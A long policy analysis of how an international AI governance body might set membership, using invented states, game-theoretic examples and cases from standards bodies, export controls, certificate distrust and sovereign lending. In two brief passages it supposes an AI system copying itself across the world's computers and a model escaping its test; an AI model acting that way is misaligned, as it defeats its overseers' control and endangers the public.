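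The severity depends on how much members must value the future for cooperation to last. Suppose that each member gains R a year while all comply. A member that cheats gains T for one year, after which cooperation ends and it gains only P a year. If a benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit today, complying is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. Members must then value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. If a breakthrough in AI raises T, the gain from cheating, to 11, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a government facing an election in six months may not meet it.

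Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal expect membership to be more restrictive where enforcement problems are severe, because a small group can more easily notice cheating and can reserve benefits for members that comply. They also expect it to be more restrictive where states are unsure of one another's aims, since a demanding entry requirement, like the IMF's Article VIII, can screen applicants. But they expect broader membership where the main dispute is over who gets what, because more members can make more trades. An AI body would probably have all these problems at once, so their theory doesn't show how large it should be.

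They also distinguish the number of actors that matter to a problem from the number that belong to the institution. Members control only the second number. If a club left Bresk out of an agreement on dangerous training runs, Bresk could still start such a run.

The usual compromise is to begin with a few committed states and admit others later. Suppose three states want ten safety tests before each dangerous run and three others would accept only two. If all six create the body together and must decide unanimously, they will probably settle on two. If the strict three begin alone with ten, and changing the rule requires every member's consent, later applicants must accept ten or stay out. They will join only if membership is worth more to them than avoiding the eight extra tests.

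Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this sequence greatly reduces the trade-off between having many members and having demanding rules. Their evidence comes from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The EU began with six countries, and later members had to adopt the laws that earlier ones had made. But members can lose their commitment after joining, as Hungary did, and can then block changes that need everyone's consent.

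Some large institutions didn't start this way. Gilligan (2004) notes that the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, admitted India in 1948, although India was among the most protectionist states in the world. The IMF opened with 39 members, and its designers do not seem to have limited membership to supporters of stable exchange rates. Gilligan also argues, on theoretical grounds, that the trade-off depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state needn't hold the others back. For example, an AI body could impose strict limits on Aldany and only light reporting duties on Dunmere.

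The later history of the trade system gives the advocates of small groups some support. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021) examines the GATT and the WTO, both of which work by consensus. Each raised its members' trade most when it had the fewest members, and the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't prove that growth caused the decline, since early members had already removed many of the easiest barriers, and later members differed in many other ways.

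### How much a club can restrain

We can compare a committed club with a broad body by multiplying, for each, the share of AI capability its members control by the share of that capability held by members who follow the rules. All the figures here are invented.

| Body | Capability covered | Compliance | Capability restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Broad body | 95% | 65% | 62% |
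| Broad body with poor compliance | 95% | 50% | 48% |

The broad body restrains more, even though its members break the rules more often. It restrains less than the club once its compliance drops below about 57 per cent (54 ÷ 95).

That threshold favours inclusion more than it seems to. Suppose the broad body consists of the club plus newcomers with another 35 per cent of world capability. If the original members still comply at 90 per cent, the body restrains at least 54 per cent of world capability, even if the newcomers ignore every rule. The club does better only if admitting the newcomers makes the original members comply less or leads everyone to adopt weaker rules.

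Aldany may stop delaying its own models when it sees Bresk release dangerous ones without a penalty. If decisions require consensus, Bresk may also block a strict test. Suppose the club's rules remove 80 per cent of the danger from a run that follows them, and the broad body's weaker rules remove 60 per cent. The club then removes about 43 per cent of the total danger and the broad body 37 per cent. A body that kept members from weakening its rules would have less reason to keep careless states out.

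The calculation also assumes that outsiders show no restraint. If the holders of a fifth of outside capability followed the rules voluntarily, the club's total would rise to 62 per cent and the broad body's to 63, which would almost eliminate the advantage of having more members.

### Dangers that need only one actor

Adding up actors' restraint makes sense when harm grows with the total amount of careless activity, but it can be badly misleading when one careless actor is enough to cause a disaster. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by how countries' efforts combine. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting helps limit climate change, whatever other countries do. One successful country is enough to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating smallpox depended on the least successful country, because the virus could spread again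 from wherever it survived.

Barrett calls problems like smallpox eradication weakest-link problems. An AI system that could copy itself across the world's computers would create a similar problem, because it would hardly matter how many other developers had been careful.

Suppose there are a hundred equally capable developers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster within ten years if unrestrained, and no chance if restrained. In the earlier example, the club leaves 46 developers unrestrained and the broad body leaves 38. The chance of at least one disaster is 99 per cent with the club (1 − 0.9^46) and 98 per cent with the broad body (1 − 0.9^38). The broad body restrains eight more developers but lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. Reducing the risk to 10 per cent would require restraining all but one of the hundred developers.

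A small group could still manage such a danger if its members included everyone able to cause it. Only a few companies can build today's most capable models, but others may soon be able to match them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars now would cost ten million in four years, and many more companies and governments could afford it.

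For weakest-link dangers, the actors with the worst records are the ones the body most needs to restrain. Turning Bresk away doesn't make its data centres safer, but making it a full member may not either, and could make matters worse by giving it access to confidential files. The body has to judge whether membership would change what Bresk does, and it can't tell that directly from a record of past accidents.

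An international body can restrain countries that aren't members, as the Financial Action Task Force does. The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips and cloud computing could refuse to supply developers that don't accept inspection. Bresk would then be subject to the rules without a vote on them. That might be safer for everyone else, but it would give Bresk a good reason to look for other suppliers and partners.

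### When the excluded build a rival

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described such responses in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). States that dislike an existing institution may move to another or create a new one to challenge it. Morse and Keohane call the second strategy competitive regime creation.

States sometimes create rivals to bodies they already belong to. Germany, Denmark and Spain, all members of the International Energy Agency, led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the older agency paid too little attention to renewable power. The older agency admitted only OECD countries, while the new one was open to every UN member. Admitting a dissatisfied state therefore may not stop it from building a rival, particularly if it has little influence over decisions.

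A rival body can do good or harm, depending on whom it attracts. The club in the earlier example restrains 54 per cent of capability. If outsiders with another 35 per cent form a looser body that restrains 30 per cent of what it covers, the two bodies together restrain about 65 per cent, more than the single broad body. But if a fifth of the club's capability then moves to the rival to escape the stricter rules, the total falls to about 57 per cent. (These figures are also invented.) A club worried about a rival should therefore pay most attention to whether its own members would leave.

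AI governance in 2026 fits this theory only partly. The new organisation in Shanghai looks like the start of a rival bloc, since few of its founding members belong to the Global Partnership on AI. But the founding members had no strict international limits on AI to escape, and they may simply want the training and technology it promises.

If a Western-led club began to make access to chips or models depend on good conduct, states that failed its test could turn to another organisation that already has a secretariat, voting rules and a powerful sponsor. China could offer them technology on easier terms if it had enough to share. Exclusion would therefore probably do more harm now than in 2023, when outsiders would have had to build an alternative from nothing.

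The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts many overlapping AI institutions with different members. A broad body could then discuss the science while a smaller one deals with military risks, but dissatisfied governments could also choose whichever forum suits them or set up new bodies that undermine the old ones. The paper calls Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI safety summit prudent for this reason, although inviting a government to a summit is much easier than giving it a vote on training runs.

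### Small groups for urgent risks

Ho and colleagues propose matching the size of the group to the problem. They think broad membership may be important when the aim is lasting agreement, even though it slows decisions. Urgent risks may at first need smaller groups, either of states at the frontier of AI or of "aligned states with relevant expertise".

A group of frontier states would have to include both the United States and China. A group of aligned states would probably leave one of them out, along with many of the developers that could cause a disaster. The aligned states might agree faster and trust one another with more secrets, but for a weakest-link danger, an agreement that doesn't bind a leading developer may achieve very little. The frontier group therefore has the better claim to act first on such dangers, even if some of its members have poor records.

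Ho and colleagues also warn that starting with a club may make it harder to enlist other countries later. Downs and his co-authors, by contrast, treat late entry as a way to protect demanding rules. Both can be right, because a country may accept strict rules it had no part in writing if membership gives it something valuable, but it may also resent them enough to stay away. The EU could offer applicants a huge market. An AI club would need a comparable benefit, and Ho and colleagues suggest access to AI technology or computing resources. But sharing powerful models widely could spread the dangers the club was meant to control.

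Later proposals differ on how much power outsiders should give up. In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues, including Ho, proposed that an international organisation certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly. Other states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to export chips to them. States can similarly keep out airlines from countries that don't meet international aviation safety standards. Certification would depend on what a country's regulators do now, so a state with a bad history could qualify by improving its oversight.

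Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a far more restrictive proposal the same year. A single multinational consortium would develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. A universal ban would deal directly with the weakest-link problem if the members could enforce it. But every country outside the consortium would have to give up the technology and trust those inside, and countries that already resent their exclusion from nuclear or AI bodies would be the hardest to persuade.

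## Should standards bodies screen their members?

Many countries that would be left out of an AI consortium already belong to the bodies that write technical standards. A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as shaping a plug, encoding a video or testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known standards. Their *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

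### How a voluntary standard gains force

Lawmakers often set a general duty and leave the details to a standard. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage the risks and keep records. A developer that follows the official European standard for one of these duties is presumed to have met it. A developer that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance some other way, so most will probably follow it.

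Buyers can also make a standard compulsory in practice. A hospital might refuse to buy diagnostic software from any company that isn't certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI.

Trade law gives some standards further force. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their compulsory product rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Dunmere might therefore have to base its product rules on a standard that Aldany and Bresk wrote. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard final appeals in trade disputes until 2019, noted that following an international standard also gives a government some protection, because judges then presume that its rule doesn't obstruct trade unnecessarily. The agreement covers products and how companies make them, but not services,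 so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI model that customers use only over the internet.

A seat on the drafting committee is valuable because small choices of wording can matter a great deal. Suppose a committee is writing a standard on reporting AI accidents, and Bresk's delegates propose to define an accident as an event that harms someone outside the company. This reasonable-sounding definition would exclude every case in which a model escaped from its test and the developer caught it in time. Companies can also make money from a standard. ISO/IEC allow a standard to require patented technology if there is a technical reason and the patent holder agrees to license it on fair terms, so a company whose invention is included can collect fees from its competitors.

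### Who can join

Some of the best-known standards bodies have very different rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's basic protocols.

| Body | Who can take part | How it approves a standard | Conditions on behaviour |
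|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | One standards body per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Participating members must keep voting and contributing |
| ITU | Any UN member state; companies and universities for a fee | Usually by consensus, with governments deciding on standards that affect policy | A state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote |
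| IEEE | Anyone can join most working groups; voters in the final ballot are members or pay a fee | Three-quarters of ballots returned, and three-quarters of the votes in favour | Some working groups require regular attendance to vote |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | "Rough consensus", without formal votes | People who disrupt discussions can lose the right to post |

None of the four requires a good safety record to join. Their rules on behaviour cover only how members take part in the work, so a company could hide accidents and still meet them all.

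Standards bodies have less reason to screen members than the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, partly because they define "consensus" differently. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group, and specify that sustained opposition is not a veto. A committee's leaders have to hear objectors and try to satisfy them, but can then record the objection and proceed.

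Open membership also lets newcomers join just to sway a vote. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO and the IEC to approve its document format, Office Open XML. Several countries became participating members shortly before the vote, and many of Microsoft's business partners joined the Swedish committee just in time to support the format. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing help in return, and Sweden's standards institute cancelled its vote. The format won approval the next year after a second round. A waiting period before new members could vote would have done more to prevent this than a safety test at entry. The test would not have stopped it, since nothing suggests that the partners had bad records.

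The main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to ISO and the IEC. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members and had published 31 standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). If only the participating members voted and none abstained, ten objectors could block a standard. The members are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep expertise in AI, so the paper warns that they could come to depend on industry. A government's AI institute cannot join separately, because each country has only one representative, but it can advise that representative or supply an expert.

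JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, belongs to the European organisations CEN and CENELEC. Here too, the voting members are national standards bodies. In both committees, a developer with a poor safety record can take part by sending engineers through a national delegation.

The paper assesses the other organisations less favourably. It describes IEEE's participants as disproportionately American and repeats a criticism that weak procedures at the ITU let through low-quality or politically motivated proposals, which led some major American companies to leave. Neither problem has much to do with whether participants behaved safely elsewhere.

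### Would a track-record test count as open?

In 2000 a committee of all WTO members agreed on six principles for writing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The openness principle requires a standards body to admit the relevant organisations from at least every WTO member, and to treat them without discrimination at every stage from proposing a standard to voting on it. Weiss (2016) interpreted the committee's decision to mean that the process makes a standard international, whatever the name of the body that wrote it. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee above SC 42, accepts the six principles, and its *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* describes its procedures as a way to safeguard them.

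The WTO Appellate Body applied the principle in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels. The United States let companies call tuna "dolphin-safe" only under strict conditions, and Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. New countries could join that agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body said this would be true only if any WTO member that expressed interest was automatically invited, which Mexico had not shown. It therefore ruled that the agreement was not an international standardising body, so the United States had no duty to use its definition.

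The WTO Appellate Body understood "open" to mean accessible without hindrance, and it treated any entry rule that puts some WTO members at a disadvantage, in law or in fact, as counting against a body's openness. Admission by consensus would clearly not qualify as open. A track-record test with fixed, published criteria has a better chance, because its defenders can say that it applies the same criteria to every applicant and that applicants are responsible for their own bad records. But a country with no AI record would be at a disadvantage through no fault of its own, so a test for membership or for voting would probably fail too. Nobody can get a final ruling on the point while the appeals system is out of action.

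Under the principle, a body could still require good behaviour in its own meetings, as ISO and the IEC do through codes of conduct. It could also screen countries outside the WTO, such as Iran and North Korea, because the principle protects only WTO members. A body that preferred strict screening could give up the special status, since the principle doesn't forbid closed groups from writing standards. Governments would then be free to ignore its standards, but that would matter less if the group's members bought most of the world's AI.

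The United States also wanted a kind of track-record test for the bodies themselves, arguing that a body should count as international only if it had developed more than one standard. The WTO Appellate Body held instead that a single standard could be enough if, for example, many countries had helped to develop it. Under that ruling, a new AI body would not have to wait years to qualify.

The openness rule is unusually demanding. IELP Blog's *Tuna* (2012) observed that even the WTO would not pass, presumably because existing members have to approve new ones. There is good reason to be stricter with standards bodies, because trade law can push a country to follow a standard it never agreed to, while a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a related case for widening access to AI standards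 bodies, especially for poorer countries, so that the standards have more legitimacy and fit different needs. A formal right to join won't achieve this if a country can't afford to send anyone.

### Huawei and American export rules

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List, after prosecutors accused the company of violating sanctions on Iran. American companies then needed a licence to give Huawei any technology that US export rules covered. The listing resembled a track-record test because it depended on alleged conduct. It restricted what American engineers could tell Huawei's engineers at standards meetings, but it did not remove Huawei from any standards body.

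Some organisations reacted at once. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies wireless devices, restricted Huawei's participation but restored it within days. Huawei remained a member of the larger bodies, including those that write standards for 5G mobile networks. American companies had to decide whether a remark in a technical discussion might count as an illegal export.

The government began making exemptions within a week and kept widening them, as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security recounts in the Federal Register (2024):

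| Date | What American companies could share in standards work |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Under a temporary licence, what was needed to develop 5G standards alongside Huawei |
| June 2020 | Certain low-level technology and software with Huawei |
| September 2022 | Low-level items and some encryption technology with many other listed companies too |
| July 2024 | The same kinds of items, now outside the export rules if they relate to a published standard or one that its drafters intend to publish |

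The 2020 exemption covered only Huawei, although many other listed companies attended the same meetings. The 2022 version was broader, but it left out more than 400 companies that the bureau had listed since June 2020 under other provisions. It also seemed to exclude work on already public standards, such as testing products for compliance.

According to the bureau, American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that listed companies shut out of a standards body might not tell it about security flaws they found. The bureau concluded that the danger of losing American influence "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology.

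The evidence for these effects comes largely from companies and standards organisations that wanted a wider exemption. The bureau received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and its account has no figures for missed meetings or withheld proposals. But the bureau had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules. The exemption is limited, since the United States still controls its more advanced technology.

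The restriction backfired because it applied only to Americans, so Huawei and everyone else could go on meeting without them. If all the governments represented in a committee had restricted Huawei together, Huawei would have lost much more, though its supporters might then have written rival standards.

### The European Union's 2022 reform

The European Commission asks three organisations, CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms body ETSI, to write standards that support EU laws. Companies from around the world belong directly to ETSI, and those with larger revenues can have more votes. In February 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had gained more votes than the bodies that represent a whole country's interests.

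A regulation adopted that December reserved certain decisions for national standards bodies from the EU and a few closely associated countries. Since July 2023, only these bodies can accept or refuse a Commission request, approve the projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Companies can still propose text and argue for it in technical meetings.

This is not a track-record test either, because a European company with a spotless record lost the same rights as a foreign company that had lied to regulators. The reform gave the decisions to national bodies, on the assumption that they will balance the interests of companies, consumers and others better than the largest companies would. That may be optimistic, because national bodies rely heavily on company experts. ISO and IEC recommend that no single organisation or group of participants should dominate,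 but a small country may have only a few people who understand frontier AI, and most of them may work for developers.

ETSI changed its rules to comply. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act from CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes, rather than from ETSI. American officials objected that the reform reduced the influence of companies from outside Europe. There is little evidence so far on whether the reform has improved the standards. JTC 21 missed its original 2025 deadline, but the reform is unlikely to be the main reason, since voting in CEN and CENELEC changed much less than in ETSI. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise its wider law on standards.

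### How browsers stop trusting a certificate issuer

Past conduct is more clearly relevant in web security. When you visit your bank's website, your browser needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate issuer checks that the applicant controls the web address and then signs a digital certificate for it. Each browser comes with a list of issuers that it accepts. One careless issuer can endanger people who have never heard of it, because it can sign a certificate for almost any website. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, and someone used a false Google certificate to spy on internet users in Iran.

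Certificate issuers and browser makers write the common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. According to AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*, these rules cover how issuers check applicants, what certificates contain and how issuers protect their cryptographic keys. But each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust.

In 2024 Google decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest issuers. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains the decision, which worked as follows:

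1. Entrust's failures became public through incident reports. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traces its problems with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others back to 2020.
2. Google compared this record with its policy, which requires an issuer's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of keeping it. It found six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress.
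3. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from the autumn. It later set the date at 12 November, to match the release of a new version of Chrome.
4. Chrome used the timestamps that public logs give to certificates. It went on accepting those from before the cut-off until they expired and rejected later ones.
5. Website owners had to find another issuer before their existing certificates ran out. If they simply bought a new one from Entrust after the cut-off, visitors saw a full-page warning.

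Organisations that still trusted Entrust could override the decision on their own computers. Mozilla and Apple announced similar restrictions within months, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor in 2025.

Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events behind Google's decision had "no security implications". He may have been right, but Google was judging what those events implied about the next one. In some cases Entrust was slow to cancel faulty certificates, and an issuer would have to cancel certificates quickly in a real attack. Those failures are therefore better evidence about future incidents than the injury rates that reassured BP before its explosions.

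Google had an obvious conflict of interest, because it runs its own certificate issuer and was judging a competitor. It also described its conclusion as an opinion. The public incident reports made the decision easier to accept, because Mozilla and anyone else could check the same evidence.

### Writing a rule and being trusted under it

Google could protect Chrome's users without expelling Entrust from the CA/Browser Forum. Helping to write a rule and being trusted under it are separate rights, and past conduct is much more relevant to the second. Other members can examine and reject a bad proposal before it takes effect, but a browser accepts a trusted issuer's certificate instantly, and the browser's user normally can't check the issuer's work. An issuer with a poor record may even give useful advice on the rules, since it knows which ones are hard to follow.

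The two rights are partly linked in the forum. To vote as an issuer, a company must pass an audit and issue certificates that at least one member's browser accepts. An issuer that every browser rejected would lose its vote, though it could still join discussions as an interested party.

People who write rules can do serious harm too. In 2006 the US government published a standard that included a method for generating random numbers, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The next year, two researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so, and the government withdrew the method in 2014. ISO had also adopted it, so an open process does not always catch a cleverly designed flaw.

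ISO's members later used that history to decide how hard to examine American proposals, and the United States kept its seat. When American delegates proposed two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, experts from several countries objected that they couldn't trust the ciphers without a fuller explanation of the design. In 2018 they kept both out of the main standard for encryption on small devices, although a narrower standard for radio tags includes them. Using a member's record to set the level of scrutiny seems sensible to me in a body that has to stay open.

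An AI body could apply the same distinction. Suppose it requires ten safety tests before any dangerous training run. Bresk could help write the tests, but it would need an inspected record of honest reporting before the body accepted Bresk's results. Dunmere, which trains no models, could also help write the tests and would have no results of its own to submit. Voting on a particular training run is closer to having one's results trusted than to writing a rule, because the decision takes effect at once and may be irreversible. The case for a track-record test is therefore stronger for those votes than for a place on the drafting committee.

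Some drafting does require trust, however. A test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen may contain details that would help a terrorist. The American exemption for standards work would be a poor guide here, because it covers low-level technology in standards that anyone can read. An open committee could write the general requirement that developers test for this ability, and a smaller group with a good record of keeping secrets could design the questions.

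### Three ways for AI institutes to take part

In 2024 *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three groups in which government AI institutes could work on standards. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration at that year's AI summit. The second centres on the United States and China, and the third is the existing membership of SC 42.

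| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier AI |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) |

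Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write and revise standards. ISO and the IEC typically revise theirs every five years, which is a long time in AI. The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements.

None of the groups selects members by conduct. The Seoul group consists mostly of like-minded countries, and the United States and China would take part because they lead in the technology. The paper mentions American suspicion of China's record in international organisations, but it responds by proposing a smaller forum where the two could negotiate directly. Such a forum suits plans for responding to incidents, which are most useful between governments that distrust each other.

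I am less convinced that safety thresholds belong with the Seoul group. The paper's reason is that countries with similar values and attitudes to risk will agree more easily, which is probably true. But a threshold determines how much danger everyone else has to live with, so outsiders have a stronger claim to a say in it than in most technical questions. The institutes could develop methods of measuring the danger, and a broader body could decide how much is acceptable.

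The paper suggests that the Seoul group could submit its standards to SC 42, which would turn them into international standards. This might conflict with the openness principle, which applies at every stage. If SC 42's members could only accept or reject a finished text, excluded countries could argue that they'd had no real part in developing it. Their complaint would be weaker if the committee could revise the text.

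The institutes may also come to act more like certificate issuers if regulators begin to rely on their tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. An institute that kept missing dangerous abilities should then lose that role, but its experts could stay on the drafting committees and explain what the tests had failed to detect.

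## How should newcomers and small actors be treated?

An applicant with an empty record may be new to the technology, may not have it at all, or may have behaved well for years without the money to prove it. A test that counts years of documented good conduct gives all three the same result, though they need different treatment.

Cassia has almost no record because its developers started last year. It will build one, and until then inspectors can examine what its developers are doing. Dunmere has no AI industry, so it won't build a record by waiting. A rule that required five years of safe training runs would permanently exclude it, even though it is the applicant least able to cause an accident and has a strong claim to a say under the affected-interests principle.

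Dunmere may also have a relevant record that it lacks the resources to document. Suppose its one high-security laboratory has handled dangerous pathogens for twenty years without a leak, but keeps its logs on paper in a language few assessors read. A full review, like the mutual evaluations described earlier, might occupy two officials for a year. If Aldany's regulator has 400 staff and Dunmere's has four (invented figures), the review would occupy half a per cent of Aldany's staff and half of Dunmere's.

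When documents are missing, an admissions committee should treat Dunmere's laboratory record as unknown, not score it as zero. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly left out rules on defence and national security, because governments often keep these unpublished and researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The study of AI companies' voluntary commitments did score missing information as zero, which makes more sense for a wealthy company than for a four-person office.

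### Why newcomers pay dues

Some distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid where people can easily change their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why, using a model of online communities.

Players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player can take a new name without penalty and then looks exactly like a real newcomer.

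If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had just cheated, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, one can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return under a new name. The group could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or troublemaker would end cooperation for everybody.

In a sturdier arrangement, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheat who takes a new name must then go through this again. Cheating gains a player one unit of payoff, so a returning cheat must lose at least that much on average from being treated as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time.

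This treats honest newcomers badly, and the whole group loses by it. If α is the share of players who leave after each round, and mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

Full cooperation would give an average of 1. When α is 0.1, the average is about 0.95, so the dues lower it by about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

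They found similar dues in real markets. Sellers on eBay might post goods to an established buyer at once but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear. When collectors traded playing cards by post, the person without a reputation had to send his card first.

### Fees, bonds and permanent names

A community can instead charge an entry fee and trust newcomers from the start. But a fee that deters the rich from cheating may exclude the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee of 100 therefore reduces a poor player's well-being by 100 units and a wealthy player's by only 1. A wealthy player gains 1 unit by cheating, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter them. A poor player won't pay that much, because they can expect only about 10 units from ten rounds of cooperation.

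The newcomer could instead deposit a bond and lose it only for misconduct. Friedman and Resnick note that this requires a central authority to judge misconduct, which many internet users would distrust. An AI body would have such an authority anyway, so a bond seems to suit it better than a fee. An honest company would get its money back, though a small one would still have to raise the money first.

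The remaining option is a permanent name. Friedman and Resnick describe an intermediary that checks each person's identity and issues them only one such name per community, without revealing who holds it. Anyone who uses a permanent name in effect promises to keep it, so other players can trust them from the first round and refuse to cooperate with players who use ordinary names. An AI body would have less need to protect anonymity, so it could keep a public register of each developer's owners, senior managers and models, and carry the old record over whenever any of these reappeared under a new name.

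Companies need such a register more than states do. In 1996, a plane flown by the US airline ValuJet crashed, killing all 110 people on board. The next year ValuJet merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. Regulators knew which company they were dealing with, but many passengers may not have. An AI developer could go further by moving its staff and model files to a new company and leaving its accident record with the old one.

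A state can rename itself too, but it keeps its territory, its neighbours and usually its debts. Cassia can't be Bresk in disguise, so the model gives other states little reason to make it pay dues. They may still worry that Cassia's regulator is inexperienced, but dues only discourage cheats from coming back and wouldn't teach the regulator anything. Friedman and Resnick studied reputation as a reason to behave well, not as evidence of skill.

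### How lenders treat first-time borrowers

Foreign lenders have long dealt with governments that have no record. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Tomz studied three centuries of foreign loans to governments. He argues that lenders charge a first-time borrower more because they don't know what kind of government it is, then lower the rate as it keeps paying. The review *Debt Default and History* summarises his three types of borrower: "stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and "lemons" default in bad times and sometimes in good ones.

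Lenders learn most about a borrower when it does something they didn't expect. They already expect a fair-weather government, one that pays only in good times, to pay during a boom. Argentina gave lenders much better evidence by keeping up payments on its national debt through the Depression of the 1930s, when most of Latin America defaulted. By the same reasoning, Cassia could shorten its probation by halting one profitable training run over a safety concern, which would be more informative than several uneventful years.

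A lender can charge new borrowers more to cover its uncertainty about how risky they are. In an invented example, half of new borrowers have a 1 per cent chance of defaulting each year, half have a 5 per cent chance, and a default costs the lender 40 per cent of the loan. The lender then has to charge a newcomer about 0.8 percentage points more than a borrower it knows to be safe. The extra charge falls to about 0.64 points after ten years without a default, and to about 0.36 after thirty.

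Lenders charge for a bad record as well. *Default Premium*, published by the International Monetary Fund, estimates how much more governments with a history of default paid than their finances would otherwise justify:

| Period | On returning to the market | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1938 | 2.5 percentage points | About 1.5 |
| 1970–2011 | About 4 percentage points | About 2 |

These figures show that lenders gradually give less weight to a bad record. They don't show what a first-time borrower paid, because they are for governments that had broken their promises.

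A lender can charge a doubtful borrower an extra half point of interest, but a body that approves training runs can only grant a doubtful member a vote or withhold it, and a wrong approval may be irreversible. The body can still copy two other things that people do when they lend to strangers.

Lenders have relied on sponsors to vouch for unfamiliar borrowers. In 1822 a Scottish adventurer, Gregor MacGregor, sold London investors bonds from Poyais, a Central American country he had made up. According to *Bonds and Brands*, investors knew so little about foreign governments that they relied on the reputation of the bank that arranged the loan, and paid more for bonds if that bank was famous. Aldany could similarly sponsor Cassia and lose some of its own rights if Cassia hid an accident. But states would sponsor their allies, and a newcomer without a powerful ally would have to wait.

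Lenders can also monitor borrowers. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* argues that borrowers with short records are the most likely to accept restrictive loan terms and extra supervision, because a reputation takes time to have an effect. Monitoring is a better model for Cassia, since the result of an inspection depends on its conduct and not on its friends.

### Entry conditions as signals

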